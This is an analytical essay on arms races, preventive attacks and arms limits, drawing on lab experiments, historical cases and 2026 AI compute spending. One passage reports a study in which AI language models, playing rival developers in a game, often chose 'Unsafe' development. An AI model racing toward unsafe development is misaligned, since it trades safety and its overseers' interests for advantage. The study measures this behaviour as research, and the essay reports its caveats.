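Another objection is that a fight always does 30 points of damage. *The Costs of Conflict* argues that damage should grow with the amount of arms, and in its model this makes cooperation more likely. A fight that ended the arming would save heavily armed rivals more, but it would also do them more damage.

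### Rejecting an offer before power shifts

Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) tested the other route to war, in which one side expects to become weaker. Two players divide a resource worth 1 in each period. The rising player makes an offer, and the declining player accepts it or starts a war that costs each of them 0.2. The winner keeps the whole resource from then on. The rising player has a 30% chance of winning a war in the first period and a 70% chance after that.

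Tingley compared games with a 30% and a 70% chance of continuing after each period. At 70%, an immediate war is worth 2.13 to the declining player, while peace is worth only 1.56 even if that player receives the whole resource in the first period, so it should reject every offer. At 30%, war is worth 0.80, and the declining player should accept any offer of at least 0.73.

He paid 72 students, 36 for each version, to play the game against a series of opponents. Each group went through all its opponents twice. In the second round of matches, the students rejected 63% of first offers when the future was likely to be long and 51% when it was likely to be short, but this difference is only marginally significant. The gap was clearer for offers of 0.7 or more, where they rejected 61% and 35%.

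The difference was smaller in the first round of matches, and Tingley attributes the change to learning. When the future was short, offers averaged 0.63, below the predicted 0.73. Students rejected almost every offer of less than half in both versions, perhaps because they thought such offers unfair. Some of the wars therefore had little to do with commitment. Tingley's model predicts no wars when the future is short, so the difference between the two versions is better evidence for the commitment problem than the total number of rejections.

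Students won an average of $17 or $24, depending on the version. Tingley left open whether political leaders would behave the same way, though he saw no reason why a longer future should have the opposite effect on them. The fixed rules are a more serious limitation for comparing arming with war. His players could not buy arms to prevent the shift in power, and McBride and Skaperdas's players could not choose how much to arm. Neither experiment can show whether people would rather match a rival's arms than attack it when they can do either.

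### Paying a rival not to fight

Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, compared binding payments, which commit the recipient to peace, with non-binding ones. In theory, a proposer who can make a binding offer will make one that strongly favours the proposer, and the other side will accept it. If the offer is not binding, the proposer should offer nothing and the two sides should always fight, because the other side should take any payment and then fight anyway (Kimbrough and Sheremeta 2014, *Why can’t we be friends*).

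Binding payments reduced conflict, but 30% of the people who received a binding offer rejected it, so the ability to enforce promises does not guarantee a deal if one side dislikes the terms. Non-binding payments also helped, contrary to the prediction. In *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, 87% of the gains from binding payments came from avoided fights. With non-binding payments, only 39% of the gains came from avoided fights. The other 61% came from lower spending on the fights that still took place, so unenforceable payments may reduce spending on a contest even when they do not prevent it.

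### Playing rival AI developers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play companies in a technology race. Their analysis covers 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company one step forward. Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps and also earned more points in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and about nine on average, and the leader at the end won 100 points. But a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out all its points. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

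Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and neither held. Players did not choose Unsafe significantly more often when the maximum risk was 60% than when it was 90%, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The rules may explain the first result. Against a rival that always played Safe, a company that chose Unsafe once in nine rounds would win the whole prize with at most a 10% risk of a setback. Like the state that arms slightly against an unarmed rival, it would gain a great deal while giving up little.

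In later, unplanned analyses, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. If a player had just chosen Safe and the two were level, the odds that it would now choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. This looks like matching, although the rules gave players no way to attack. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. Players who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe after both had played Safe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

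Two companies that always play Safe for nine rounds can expect 59 points each. Two that always play Unsafe can expect 61 points each if the maximum risk is 10%, 27 if it is 60% and 7 if it is 90%. At the lowest risk, racing makes both companies better off, so there is no commitment problem. The game also differs from an arms race because each company bears only its own risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people would act if one company's accident could harm both.

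Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI language models play the same game. Seven models played the two-company version, and their results differed widely. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

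The averages were similar, but the players behaved differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. They found all eleven among the human players, whereas every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into two. People's choices depended mostly on the rival's previous move. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on the gap between the companies, and those of two Gemini models depended more on the level of risk.

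In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When a short description in the prompt gave its executive one of the two highest levels on a six-level risk scale, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last.

It is also uncertain whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models, which may have understood more. In another test, they told the same small model different stories about the game and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories changed its choices when P stood for Safe, but none did when Q stood for Safe.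 They treat this result with caution because the model had also failed a comprehension test.

The training data of language models probably includes many accounts of prisoner's dilemmas and AI races, and developers also train the models to avoid harm. The models' moves may reflect those texts or that training rather than the payoffs. Pham and colleagues warn against treating the rate of Safe choices as a measure of how safe a model is in general.

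## The historical record of arms races, preventive attacks and arms limits

Governments, unlike the players in these experiments, have long been able to choose between matching a rival's arms and attacking it. Their choices are harder to interpret than the students' because wars are rare, leaders hide their reasons, and no one can test how 1914 would have gone if the Russian army had been smaller.

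### What an armed peace costs

Fearon tracks the army sizes of nine major powers since 1816. Armies grew for the two world wars and have since shrunk in most of those countries, but no major power has disarmed by choice. He estimates that the median country spent about 1.5% of its gross domestic product (GDP) on its military in 2012.

Military spending has since risen as a share of GDP. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026), the world spent $2,887 billion on its militaries in 2025, or 2.5% of world GDP and $352 per person. Spending rose for the eleventh year in a row, and its share of GDP was the highest since 2009. Among the 40 countries that spend the most, the median share was 2.3%, up from just under 2% in 2016. Russia, Ukraine and Israel, which were fighting long wars, accounted for only 11% of the world total, so most of the money came from countries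 that were close to peace.

The worked example based on Fearon's 2018 model gives a burden of 2.5% when *m* is about 0.055, which means an attacker with equal forces would win about one time in twenty. The example's numbers are invented, but the comparison suggests that the typical country today faces rivals who find conquest either very hard or not worth the trouble. Some countries' burdens were much higher in 2025, including Ukraine's at 40%, Algeria's at 8.8% and Israel's at 7.8%.

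Fearon's theory ties these differences to what a rival would gain from conquest, what a war would cost it and how easily it could win. Much of the pattern fits the theory. Poland, which borders both Russia and Ukraine, spends 4.5% of its GDP, while Switzerland spends 0.8%. Algeria and Morocco are the two biggest spenders in Africa, and SIPRI names their quarrel over Western Sahara as the main cause of their spending. South Africa has no such rival and spent 19% less in 2025 than in 2016.

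Domestic politics explains other parts of the pattern better. Mexico increased its military spending by 71% in 2024 and cut it by a third in 2025, although the threat from foreign armies had not changed. Germany's military spending passed 2% of GDP in 2025 for the first time since 1990, after a reform exempted most of it from the country's limit on government debt. The Russian threat gave Germany a reason to spend, but the debt rule helped determine how much it could spend. Alliance politics matters too. Spain raised its spending by 50% and Belgium by 59% in a single year, which looks more like an effort to reach NATO's target of 2% of GDP than a response to a sudden threat on their borders.

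The theory is also hard to disprove with such figures. Nobody can observe offensive advantage or how much a government values its neighbour's territory, so an analyst can usually find estimates of both that fit a country's budget after the fact.

The military balance between the United States and China has shifted even though neither country has devoted a rising share of its income to arms. China's military spending rose by 62% between 2016 and 2025 but stayed at about 1.7% of GDP because its economy grew as well, while American spending fell from 3.4% to 3.1% of GDP. The United States spent 3.2 times as much as China in 2024 and 2.8 times as much in 2025. To keep the 2024 ratio, it would have had to spend about $120 billion more in 2025, or 0.4% of its GDP. Most of the fall in the ratio that year came from a drop in American military aid to other countries, which SIPRI counts as the donor's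 spending, so it is weak evidence of a change in forces in the Pacific. But the longer trend is the sort of power shift that a rival cannot stop with a single arms buildup.

### Do arms races lead to war?

Politicians have drawn opposite lessons from the two world wars. Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, blamed the arms race for the First World War, and the peacemakers of 1919 agreed with him. As History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* recounts, the 1930s seemed to show instead that war came because France, Britain and the United States had failed to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan. During the Cold War, peace campaigners relied on the first lesson and opponents of the Soviet Union on the second.

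In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) examined whether disputes between states were more likely to become wars after an arms race. He measured how quickly each side had been arming before 99 disputes and multiplied the two growth rates to get an index, which he meant to be high only if both sides had built up fast at the same time. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

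Critics soon objected to how he had produced the gap between 82% and 4%. Multiplying the two states' growth rates can confuse a race with a one-sided build-up. If one state's arms grow by 30% a year and its rival's by 3%, the product is 90, almost the same as when both grow by 9.5%. Critics also objected to the choice of disputes, because a large war appears in such data as many separate pairs of enemies. In the First World War, Germany and Austria-Hungary fought Russia, France and Britain, which makes six pairs from a single crisis. Counting each pair as independent evidence makes the link between arms races and war look much better supported than it is.

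Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, recoded the data for serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. He found that 3 of 13 disputes after an arms race led to war (23%), compared with 9 of 73 without one (12%). With so few cases, a difference of that size would appear by chance about three times in ten. Arms races were also a poor predictor of war, since 10 of the 13 disputes that followed one did not lead to war, and 9 of the 12 wars had no arms race before them.

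In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) tested the competing measures of arms races on the competing lists of disputes. The link between arming and escalation was positive and statistically significant in every combination, and removing the pairs of disputing states from the world wars changed the findings little. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) replied that another correlation would not resolve much, and that researchers needed to work out whether arms races cause wars directly, cause them through some other step, or merely appear alongside them.

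Another weakness of all these studies is that they examined only disputes. If arms races prevent some disputes, the data omit those successes. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals race, and 10 have a dispute and 5 of those go to war, while another 100 pairs do not race, and 40 have a dispute and 10 of those go to war. Racing looks dangerous because half of the racers' disputes end in war, compared with a quarter of the others', but the racers go to war half as often overall.

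Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, looked for a deterrent effect by identifying arms races among strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, whether or not the rivals had a dispute. They found no sign of one. Arms races were associated with more disputes and more wars, and this remained true when they modelled the outbreak of disputes and escalation to war separately.

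| Study | What it counts | After an arms race | Without an arms race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 disputes | 82% became wars | 4% became wars |
| Diehl | 86 major-power disputes, 1816–1970 | 23% became wars | 12% became wars |
| Sample | Several measures and lists of disputes | War significantly more likely | |
| Gibler and colleagues | Strategic rivals, 1816–1993 | More disputes and more wars | |

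The later studies make it hard to argue that arms races prevent conflict on average, but they do not show that the weapons cause it. An arms race can instead result from an expected or planned war. Two governments that expect to fight will both buy arms, and a government that plans to attack will buy them early, as Germany did in the 1930s.

It is also difficult to tell which rivals are in an arms race. Ioannis Nioutsikos writes that research on Greece and Turkey has reached a stalemate because a mutual build-up is an arms race only if each side is arming because of the other, and motives are hard to measure. Between 2016 and 2025, Greek military spending rose by 35% and Turkish spending by 94%, but these figures don't measure how much of either increase was a response to the other country.

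The models in earlier sections also predict no simple correlation between arms races and war. In Fearon's 2011 draft, equal rivals that build up together end up safer, whereas rivals that expect the race to be too expensive fight before it begins. These datasets would count the latter conflicts as wars without an arms race, along with most preventive attacks on a rival that had only started to build. The cost of arming could therefore play a large role in causing war even if few arms races end in war.

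*Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* examines why states enter arms races at all. Because races are expensive, states should prefer to settle their disagreements first, so fear of a rival is not a sufficient explanation. The article argues that states race to reveal information about themselves when they are uncertain and the stakes are high, and its statistical tests support that account. But rivals that do not expect a settlement to last will arm even with perfect information, and a dataset of high-stakes rivalries probably contains many pairs that are both uncertain about each other and doubtful that a settlement would last.

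### Germany before 1914

Two famous arms races, studied in detail, show more than the averages do about whether rivals match each other's arming or attack. In the earlier race, the rivals began by matching each other on land and at sea.

Germany started building a large battle fleet around 1900, and Britain outbuilt it. In 1912 Britain sent its war minister, Lord Haldane, to Berlin to discuss limits, but the talks failed because Germany wanted a promise of neutrality that Britain would not give. The naval race still slowed without a war or a treaty. By 1913 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who had created the German fleet, publicly accepted a ratio of ten German battleships to sixteen British ones.

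Germany slowed its naval building partly because it needed the money for its army. It passed a large army bill in 1912 and a larger one in 1913, which added more than 100,000 men and required a special tax on wealth. France responded that year by lengthening military service from two years to three. Russia then adopted a programme to add nearly half a million men to its peacetime army by 1917, while French loans paid for railways that would carry Russian troops to the German border faster.

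Before 1914, Germany could not easily match Russia's arms build-up. In *Public Finance and National Security* (1994), the historian Niall Ferguson argued that Germany was spending a smaller share of its income on defence than France or Russia. It was rich enough to spend more, but its federal government had few taxes of its own, and its parliament and member states fought over who should pay. If he was right, a Germany able to tax more freely would have felt less need to fight. The limit on its arming was political, but it had the same effect as an economic one. According to a later account by Germany's foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would complete its armaments in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it still had a chance.

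The episode fits both ways the models connect arms to war. A state that cannot afford the next round of arming may prefer war to the cost of an armed peace, as in Coe's account, or it may attack because it expects to lose ground. These explanations are hard to separate here, since Germany expected to lose ground because it could not pay to keep up. Moltke's remark supports the second explanation more directly, because he spoke about timing, not expense.

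The German army planned to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn on Russia, but the war lasted more than four years and killed about two million German soldiers. In the terms of the model, the army's leaders believed that *m* was high and the cost of war low. Both beliefs make it harder for a given level of arms to keep the peace. Many historians give more weight to Germany's ambitions, Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia or the alliances than to the arms race. On any of those accounts, the Russian programme mainly affected when the war began.

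### The Soviet-American race

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, and a large lead for years afterwards. As a declining power that still had a large advantage, it was a strong candidate to launch a preventive war. Some American officers and public figures called for one, but the government rejected the idea in NSC-68, its 1950 policy paper on Cold War strategy, and chose to build up its forces instead.

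The American stockpile then grew to a peak of about 31,000 warheads in the late 1960s, and the Soviet one to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s. *Atomic Audit* (1998), edited by Stephen Schwartz, put American spending on nuclear weapons at about $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars. Military spending took about 9% of American economic output in the late 1960s. The Central Intelligence Agency put the Soviet share at around 15% or more in the 1980s, from a much smaller economy.

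The stockpiles are larger than Fearon's model can easily explain. A nuclear war would have cost either side more than any territory was worth, and in the model, neither side needs arms when the cost of war is high enough. Each side may have feared a surprise attack that would destroy its weapons on the ground. That fear makes a breakout thinkable again and justifies more weapons, and more types of them, so that enough would survive. Domestic politics may also have played a part. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy attacked the government over a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By the following year, satellite photographs showed that the gap favoured the United States, which nevertheless built 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

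| Sign | Germany and its rivals, to 1914 | United States and Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a build-up | Army bills in 1912 and 1913, then war while Russia's expansion was unfinished | More missiles, bombers and submarines, with no attack |
| Levelling off | At sea after 1912, but not on land | American stockpile peaked in the 1960s, Soviet in the 1980s |
| Interest in limits | Naval talks failed because Germany wanted Britain's neutrality | Both signed limits on missiles and missile defences in 1972 |
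| Threats of force | Generals urged war as Russia's programme advanced | Worst crises came by 1962, while the American lead was large |

The last row supports costly arming less clearly than the others. The most dangerous confrontations, over Berlin and then over Soviet missiles in Cuba, happened when the United States was far ahead and the Soviet Union was trying to catch up. Confrontations became less frequent once both sides had forces that could survive an attack, as the models predict when a breakout is no longer worthwhile.

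A single peaceful outcome cannot show how safe the Cold War arms race was. If the Cuban crisis had gone differently, historians would cite the same build-up as an obvious cause of war. It is also uncertain how much mutual fear, rather than each side's aims, drove the race. The largest arms cuts came only after the Soviet leadership under Mikhail Gorbachev had changed its aims, and then after the Soviet Union had broken up.

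### Attacking instead of matching

Preventive attacks should be most tempting against nuclear weapons programmes. A finished bomb shifts power quickly, and a programme usually depends on a few large buildings that an attacker can sometimes destroy from the air in one night.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) covers cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. The study found that attacking or considering an attack was more likely when the two states had fought before, when the country building the weapons was highly autocratic, and when the two governments' foreign policies were far apart. These are signs of how much the attacker feared the particular country that would have the bomb. A shift in power did not by itself lead to an attack.

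Most of the attacks in those years happened during wars already under way. The Allies sabotaged and bombed the plant in occupied Norway that supplied heavy water to Germany, and Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s. The clearest cases outside an existing war are the Israeli strikes on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor in 2007, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. Lists of countries that have explored or pursued nuclear weapons include about 30, so about one in ten was attacked outside an existing war.

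None of the ten countries that have built nuclear weapons had its facilities attacked before it succeeded, though rivals considered attacking several of them. American officials studied a strike on China's programme before its first test in 1964, and the Soviet Union raised the possibility in 1969. The United States prepared options against North Korea's reactor in 1994 and then signed an agreement to freeze it, which broke down in 2002. In each case the government that felt threatened judged that the consequences of an attack would be too severe or the benefits too small, and relied on its own weapons or on diplomacy.

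The one-in-ten rate may understate the importance of attack because, as Debs and Monteiro argued, a believable threat can stop a programme before it starts, and such cases do not appear in the list of strikes. But the rate may overstate the importance of attack in rivalries between major powers, since Iraq, Syria and Iran were all much weaker than the states that attacked them.

Attacks also have a mixed record of ending the danger. After the 1981 attack, Iraq moved its nuclear work into secret facilities and expanded it, and inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War found a far larger programme than Western governments had suspected. Eight months after the strikes of June 2025, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Common Dreams' *'Wars, Uncertainty, and Geopolitical Upheaval' Led to 2025 Global Military Spending Surge* (2026) reports that this war cost American taxpayers an estimated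 $63 billion within about two months, more than eight times what SIPRI says Iran spent on its military in 2025.

Iran's military spending fell 5.6% in 2025, to slightly below its 2016 level, while Israel's more than doubled over the same decade. An index based on military spending, like Wallace's, would therefore have recorded the 2026 attack as a war without a preceding arms race.

### Why limits are rare

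Rivals seldom agree to limit their arms, even though an armed peace is expensive and attack is risky. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle is monitoring. A state will not limit its arms unless it can check that its rival is doing the same, but the inspections this requires may also reveal where the rival's forces are and how to destroy them.

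The worked example from Fearon's model shows how inspections can defeat an arms agreement. At *m* = 0.2, an agreement to stop using arms as bargaining leverage would let each state cut its spending from 0.20 to 0.11. Suppose that verifying the cut requires inspectors to visit bases and factories, and that what they learn would make a surprise attack more likely to succeed, raising *m* to 0.3. Each state would then need at least 0.20 to keep the peace, so the agreement would save nothing. If the inspectors learned enough to raise *m* to 0.4, each state would need 0.40 and would be better off without the agreement. Without inspectors, neither state would know whether the other had kept to 0.11.

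In Fearon's 2011 draft, monitoring is purely beneficial, whereas Coe and Vaynman also account for the harm it does to the side being monitored. Whether a limit is possible then depends on how easily outsiders can count the weapon and how much the counting reveals. The same two factors would matter for limits on AI development.

Coe and Vaynman examine Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the competition among the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. These races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq is an example of how inspections can endanger the inspected side. The United Nations sent inspectors to confirm that Saddam Hussein had given up his forbidden weapons. In 1999, weeks after the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, the press reported that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security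 services. Even a government that had disarmed would have had a reason to keep such inspectors out.

In the Cold War, the Soviet Union had more secrets to protect and resisted inspection harder. Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that each side let the other's aircraft photograph its territory, and Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the plan as spying. Talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests stalled because the Soviet Union would accept only two or three inspections a year and the United States insisted on at least seven. In 1963 the two countries settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory.

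Satellites later allowed each side to count the other's missile silos and submarines, so the 1972 agreement on offensive weapons limited launchers. Neither side could count warheads this way, and the agreement did not limit them. Over the following decade both sides fitted several warheads to each missile, and the American strategic arsenal roughly doubled. On-site inspections began only in the late 1980s, after Gorbachev had concluded that the savings from arms control outweighed the loss of secrecy.

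Monitoring may not be the main obstacle. Some agreements fail because one side thinks it will win the race, or because the proposed ratio would lock in its inferiority, as Germany believed in 1912. Coe and Vaynman's account applies best where both sides would have wanted the limit if they could have verified compliance, but even leaders who do not want a limit have an incentive to complain about inspection.

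### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

Battleships were unusually easy to count. Each took about three years to build, and foreign naval officers could watch the few shipyards that built them. Counting a rival's battleships revealed little about how to sink them. The treaty limiting them, which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed in Washington in February 1922, did not provide for inspections.

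The three largest navies were heading for a new arms race. The United States had begun building a fleet meant to be second to none, and Japan's navy was taking close to a third of its government's budget. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington Naval Conference in 1921 by proposing that the countries stop building, scrap many ships, both finished and under construction, and accept fixed ratios between their fleets. The final treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It limited new battleships to 35,000 tons, and the countries agreed not to start any for ten years, with a few exceptions.

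The limits made a breakout slow. Japan's quota equaled nine ships of the largest permitted size. Building one more in secret would have taken three years and enlarged the fleet by one-ninth, and other governments would probably have noticed the work. A country that wanted to leave the treaty had to give two years' notice.

Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage and accepted 60%. American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic cables and knew that Tokyo would give way, an advantage that complete-information models leave out. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortified bases in most of the western Pacific, so the American fleet would have had to fight near Japan without a major base west of Hawaii. In terms of Fearon's model, the treaty lowered the offensive advantage along with the number of ships, which made the lower numbers safer for both sides.

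After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, naval spending fell sharply, and the countries largely kept to the battleship limits for 14 years. Rivalry moved to ships whose numbers the treaty had not limited, such as cruisers, which are smaller and faster than battleships. The treaty capped the size of each cruiser, and the navies began to build them up to that maximum. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on a limit for each country's total cruiser fleet. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set one, but many Japanese officers saw their country's share as a humiliation, and a nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted it.

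Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the treaty's battleship limits expired at the end of 1936. Japan then began building the battleship *Yamato* behind screens, at nearly twice the old maximum size. The United States responded by building more ships, and in 1940 Congress voted to expand the navy by about 70%. Japanese planners calculated that their fleet, at about 70% of the American one in 1941, would be down to about 30% by 1944. Japan could not match American shipyards, and an American oil embargo in the summer of 1941 was running down the fuel its navy needed to fight. The United States offered to lift the embargo only if Japan withdrew from China. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, when the ratio was as good as it was ever going to be.

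## What spending on AI compute shows

Navies in the 1920s could count each other's battleships by watching the shipyards. AI companies can follow each other's building almost as easily, because the largest report their capital spending every quarter. Only the spending a company would not have made without rivals counts as arming, and the reports don't separate it from the rest.

### How much the companies are building

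Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, mostly on data centres and the chips inside them. After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year. The total changed little with their later reports. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), an investor's running tally of their results, put it at $720–740 billion at the end of October.

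| Company | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October | Spent, July to September | Free cash flow, July to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $78.7bn | −$33.5bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $51.4bn | −$9.1bn |
| Microsoft | Over $140bn (estimate) | $170bn | $45.2bn | $18.6bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn | $34.9bn | −$2.1bn |
| Total | Over $640bn | $720–740bn | $210.2bn | |

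Free cash flow is the cash a company has left from its operations after paying for capital investment. The cash-flow figures for Amazon and Microsoft come from the Financial Times, as reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

Not all of this money buys AI compute. Only about two-thirds of Amazon's third-quarter spending went to its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). But the totals also leave out some AI data centres. Meta, for example, owns only 20% of two projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will pay rent on them from 2028 and 2029.

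The four companies can no longer easily pay for this building out of their income. They invested $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and took in $498 billion from their operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier they had invested $257.4 billion out of $401.7 billion. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares, on which they spent over $66 billion in the same months of 2025. The four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies' capital spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, $163 billion more than they would have available to pay for it.

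Newer competitors, as well as these four, own the largest single sites. Epoch AI, a research group, ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Its owner, SpaceX, has planned to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027, more than Amazon's total planned investment for 2026.

Estimates for China are rougher, because much of the money comes from government bodies. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that China would spend $84–98 billion on AI infrastructure that year, between a fifth and a quarter of what the four American companies spent on capital investment of all kinds. American military spending was 2.8 times China's in the same year, so the gap in compute spending appears to be wider than the gap in military spending. Chinese companies may be able to build more for the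 same money, but they cannot freely buy the best chips.

Compute also wears out faster than most weapons. Alphabet spent about 65% of its third-quarter technical investment on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. Just keeping the same number of servers running would mean replacing about a sixth of them every year. In Fearon's 2011 draft, upkeep can make an armed peace too expensive to maintain. An AI race that levelled off would still cost its competitors a great deal.

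### Are the companies matching each other?

In an arms race, each side builds because of what the other has or could soon have. The four companies' spending plans have risen together. When Alphabet raised its spending forecast in July 2026, the shares of Meta and Amazon fell about 3.5%. The Israeli business site CTech attributed the fall to investors' fears that the other companies would raise their forecasts too, and Meta and Amazon both did so that month.

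The earlier increases are harder to explain as responses to a rival. Meta and Alphabet raised their plans when they reported results on the same Wednesday in April, Meta to $125–145 billion, according to Fortune (2026), and Alphabet to $180–190 billion. Neither could have been reacting to the other's announcement, although each could have expected it. Rising demand for AI or more expensive chips would also push all four plans up at once.

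Executives' statements about risk are more revealing. On an earnings call in July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than that of investing too much. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the greater danger.

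A simple example shows how rivalry can lead to such a judgement. Suppose that a company will need either $100 billion or $150 billion of capacity next year, with equal probability. If it builds the extra $50 billion and doesn't need it, it loses half of that sum, so building carries an expected loss of $12.5 billion. Without a rival, customers whom the company cannot serve will wait, and it loses only $10 billion if it is short, an expected loss of $5 billion. It does better not to build. With a rival, those customers leave for good and the loss is $40 billion, an expected loss of $20 billion, so the company builds. Its rival makes the same calculation, and half the time each has $50 billion of idle capacity.

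The company in this example could truthfully tell investors that it was building to meet demand, because it might need the capacity. But it also has rivals, which is why it won't risk running short. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, gave both reasons to employees in November 2025, according to the news-summary site HyperAI. He said Google had to double its capacity every six months to keep up with demand, and that infrastructure was the most critical and expensive part of the AI race.

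Meta comes closest to building for the sake of the race. It has no large cloud business through which to rent out spare capacity, and it committed itself before it had a competitive model. In *Muse Wonder* (2026), an episode of the podcast Cheeky Pint, Zuckerberg recalled deciding to spend $100 billion or $200 billion when "we haven't seen the models yet". His chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said it was "not clear at all that it was going to work" (NDTV, *Mark Zuckerberg Took $200 Billion AI Bet Before Knowing It Would Work*). Meta's chief financial officer had warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms" (Witman, 2026, *A 44-minute call and a memo*).

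This is still not proof, because a company may take a large gamble on a new product even if nobody else is making one. Meta's gamble had also produced some results by October 2026. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had used its new assistant, Muse, in its first six weeks, and The Business Times' *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (2026) reports that Meta had not launched it worldwide partly because it needs so much compute.

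Long contracts make the build-up hard to reverse. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion in future purchases, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026. The states in Fearon's models cannot commit to restraint, while Alphabet has contracts that commit it to further purchases. Even if all four companies agreed to slow down, each would first have to get out of such contracts or find another use for what it had ordered.

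### Other reasons to build

Ordinary demand explains much of the spending by the three cloud companies. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026). Revenue from Microsoft's Azure cloud service had risen 48% in a year, and Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled. In April, Pichai said that Google's cloud would have earned more with enough capacity. By then, customers had signed up for over $460 billion of future services (The Next Web, *Alphabet and Amazon outpace Meta in AI*, 2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts in February that AWS was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could install it (Invezz, *Inside Big Tech's $700B AI spend in 2026*, 2026).

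These are companies' own accounts of their investments, but the revenue is real. Some of the largest buyers of cloud computing, however, are AI developers that spend their investors' money to keep up with one another. A cloud company that serves them is not racing, but some of the demand for its services may come from a race.

Expected profit can justify building ahead of demand. Jassy called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said that AWS could have a trillion dollars in yearly revenue within five to ten years. Zuckerberg expects Muse to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. A company that believes such forecasts would build a great deal even if it had no rivals. But profits on that scale may depend on staying ahead of rivals, in which case the forecasts already include the value of beating them.

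Investors' enthusiasm, which should drive a speculative bubble, was not driving the build-up in October. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day, cutting its value by about $500 billion, and Amazon's fell about 7%. Both companies still told investors to expect much higher spending in 2027. Lenders have been more willing than shareholders to finance the build-up, so a credit bubble is still possible.

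Shareholders also have limited power to stop this spending. Meta announced a new class of non-voting shares in October, which will help it raise money while Zuckerberg keeps control. Founders who do not answer to shareholders can spend more than the race requires, much as some players in the contest experiments paid for a worthless prize.

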